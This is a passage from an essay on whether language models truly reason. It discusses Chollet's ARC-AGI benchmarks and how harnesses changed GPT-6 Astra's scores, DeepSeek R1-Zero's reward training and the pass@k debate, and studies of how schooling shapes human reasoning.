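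Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, though it accepts the efficiency as one sign of intelligence. The definition also concerns intelligence rather than reasoning. If one student takes ten years to learn to prove a theorem and a classmate takes one, the first is a slower learner, but both are reasoning when they prove it.

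Chollet formally distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. He counts a neural network's training procedure as part of the intelligent system, and the finished network as a skill program. Taken literally, this would make a chatbot a product of intelligence, like a proof on paper. That seems right for a network that plays one game, but it fits a reasoning model badly, because such a model can work out the rules of a new game without any change to its weights. Chollet's more recent tests measure this ability.

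### Puzzles designed to resist practice

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. They rely on core knowledge, the psychologists' term for what people seem to know from birth or very early in life, such as that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official test uses unpublished puzzles, so memorizing the public ones isn't enough.

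The winner of the first public ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models did poorly until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason before answering. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

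Some of this progress probably came from practice. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. The foundation believes that leading models have been trained this way, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC puzzles use this code for colors, but the prompt hadn't mentioned it. If the foundation is right, these models prepared as Peter did rather than as Nora did, provided the private puzzles stayed private.

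ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

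level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation caps the reward for beating the baseline and gives more weight to later levels.

It also says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person could finish them all. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

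### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves.

With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote and lost the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed older parts of the conversation when they got too long. A person would also play worse if she forgot her earlier thinking after every move and had only her notes.

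Both tests used the same collection of unpublished games, with several settings for how much Astra reasoned before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter supplied memory, so this doesn't mean that the software solved the games. Some harnesses also supply strategies. With one that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark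 but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, while the lower one is better for comparing it with other models. TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI had reported 38.3% for Sol with its reasoning retained. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but the title of OpenAI's report, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), mentions only a tripling, so Sol's two scores may not come from the same set of games.

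With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still gave the same two results on October 28.

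Counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game, but Chollet's definition also covers what the player brings to it. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic finished the model after the format became public, so it could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning checked for this using Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though they can't show what data Anthropic used. A similar test of Astra would help show how much of its score comes from such training.

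Even a perfect score would leave doubt about what the games measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, partly because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear endings.

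### Reward without worked examples

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, is the best-known model that became good at reasoning problems without a teacher like Rosa's. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how most developers had first trained models to imitate good worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped that stage. It told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer and rewarded correct answers in the right format, whatever the reasoning was like.

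During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when researchers took its most common answer over several attempts. Its responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues stress that nobody had explicitly taught it to do so. ARC Prize measured 14% on ARC-AGI-1 for R1-Zero and 15% for R1, which was also trained on worked examples, so the examples seem to have made little difference there.

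But R1-Zero went without worked examples only in this last stage of training. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. That much text must include many worked solutions and many examples of people noticing their own mistakes. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. The reward may have taught R1-Zero new ways to reason, or it may only have made the model use more often the ones it had already learned.

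### A 2 percent chance

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving base models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

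pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will nearly always fail if it gets only one. With 256 attempts, it has about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶).

Training can therefore raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

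Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reward made existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones.

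Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of the 25 it answered. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming problems are a further check, because a randomly guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

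A valid proof doesn't come about by luck, so a base model that writes one must have some of the ability needed. But if only 2% of its attempts succeed, it would write about five correct solutions in 256 attempts, and that score doesn't show that it could identify them. A student who handed in 256 proofs without knowing which five were correct would not get much credit.

By Broome's standard, a reasoner's right answer is the one that would come up most often. A correct answer that the base model gives only 2% of the time could still be the most common if its other answers are scattered over hundreds of numbers. But if half of those other answers are the same wrong number, the occasional correct answer is more like a slip. In that case, training by reward can do more than save time, because it can change which answer the model gives most often.

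Several researchers dispute the finding. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that much longer training let a model solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. The same year, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its chain of thought and its answer were correct. By that standard, the trained model kept its advantage on AIME even with many attempts. Both teams' checks of the chains have weaknesses, because Wen and colleagues had another model judge them, and Yue and colleagues read a small number themselves.

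The order of the training problems may matter too. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, they all earn the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce. Starting with easier problems could give the model some successes to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

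Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. It beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Their results suggest that training on worked solutions, like Rosa's lessons, added something new, while rewarding correct answers mostly made the model more reliable.

Neither view of what training does supports the critic who says that trained reasoning doesn't count. Yue and colleagues argue that the base model could already produce the reasoning before anyone rewarded it, while their opponents argue that the model learned to reason in new ways, as students do.

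### Learning to answer a stranger's question

People also need training for some kinds of reasoning that educated adults take for granted. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people in remote parts of Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what color the bears were there.

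Many of the unschooled people wouldn't answer, saying that they had never been to the north or that Luria should ask someone who had. People with even a little schooling usually answered "white". Luria concluded that schooling and new ways of working had changed how people reasoned.

But the refusals were often well reasoned. One man told Luria that only someone who had been there could answer. He reasoned that if he could answer, he would have been there, and he hadn't been there, so he couldn't answer. This argument has the same form as Ana's about the shop. He drew the conclusion correctly but declined to reason from a stranger's premises.

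Luria couldn't easily separate the effects of schooling from those of literacy. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole could, because they studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learn to read and write their own script outside school. They reported in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) that literacy in Vai did little to improve performance on syllogisms, while schooling in English helped. In earlier work, Scribner had noticed that people who reasoned from the stated premises nearly always got the answer right, whether or not they had been to school.

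Later research supports the idea that school teaches people when to reason this way more than how. In a 2005 study of Brazilian adults with little or no schooling, Maria Dias and colleagues found that they reasoned better when the premises were about a distant planet, where their own experience was irrelevant. They had the ability but didn't always use it, which is a little like what Yue and colleagues believe about models.

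Statistical reasoning seems to need more teaching. Two weeks into a baseball season, the best batter often has an average of .450, but nobody finishes a season that high. Many people attribute this to pitchers adjusting or batters getting tired, and overlook that extreme averages are more likely over a few games than over many. In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett showed that a short lesson on this principle improved people's answers to everyday problems, including on subjects the lesson hadn't covered. When Fong and Nisbett tested people two weeks after such a lesson, some of the improvement on subjects it hadn't covered had faded.

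Patricia Cheng and colleagues reported in 1986 that a semester of formal logic barely improved students' performance on Wason's four-card task. But when a lesson does work, nobody thinks that the student who now explains the batting average correctly is only simulating statistical reasoning. These studies also show that people's reasoning depends on their knowledge of the subject, though perhaps less than a model's does. That makes it hard to accept the contrast in *ARC-AGI-3*, which claims that a model's reasoning depends on such knowledge and a person's doesn't.

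### Trillions of words

The amount of training makes the comparison with school less convincing. DeepSeek-V3's training data contains 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 250,000 years to read them. By a common estimate, a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13, or around one for every 100,000 in the model's training data.

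The figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and trying things. The model also learns several languages, a great deal of chemistry and the plots of thousands of novels, so much of its training text has nothing to do with reasoning. Even so, a 13-year-old can follow a short proof, while a model trained on the same amount of language could barely write a paragraph. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, this counts heavily against the model.

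The amount of training data a model needed counts much less against the claim that the finished model reasons, because that claim depends on how the model now gets from premises to conclusion. But the amount of data affects how we should interpret a correct answer. When a teenager solves a problem, we can be fairly sure that she hasn't seen a hundred others like it. We can't be sure of that with a model, so its correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning unless the problem is demonstrably new, as the unit distance problem was.

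People also keep learning after their training ends. If Rosa struggles with a proof on Monday, she will probably find a similar one easier on Tuesday. A model's weights normally stay the same after its developer releases it, so it doesn't improve with practice in this way. Astra's two scores show how much losing earlier reasoning can matter, even within a single game.

Developers can save notes between conversations or retrain a model, so this difference may shrink. People with amnesia can still reason, so the difference doesn't show that models can't. The difference matters more for work that takes months, where a person's judgment improves during the work.

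### Evolution as training

Defenders of language models sometimes reply that people had an enormous amount of training too, over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, a baby resembles a model that has finished most of its training and needs only a few more examples.

Chollet accepts part of this. He thinks people are born with assumptions about objects, goals, numbers and space, and that these are why they learn some things so quickly. But he argues that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that matter for survival and reproduction in environments that stay stable for a long time. He notes that much of this information is ancient and shared with other animals, particularly other primates.

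The size of the genome also limits how much information people can inherit genetically. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, each of which can store two bits, for a total of around 750 megabytes. That is a tiny fraction of the text a model trains on, and most of the genome has little to do with reasoning.

A small amount of information can still make a large difference. The program that trains a language model may take up only a few pages, but trillions of words would be useless without it. Evolution might similarly have given people an excellent learning procedure instead of a store of knowledge. But in that case evolution corresponds to the engineers who wrote the program, as Scott Alexander's comparison suggests, and the model's trillions of words should still be compared with what a child hears and sees.

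The reply also works better for some tasks than for others. Chollet cites studies in which people were very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, which resembles a task our ancestors faced. When asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Evolution could hardly have trained anyone to do algebra, which is only a few thousand years old. People learn algebra using abilities that evolved for something else, while a model is trained on millions of pages about algebra itself.

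Chollet deliberately built the ARC tests on assumptions that people seem to be born with. Someone who tries one of the games for the first time already expects objects to persist and some of them to pursue goals. Chollet says a system without these assumptions is at a disadvantage. Some of what a model learns from text and pictures may therefore only make up for what evolution gave people, and nobody knows how much.
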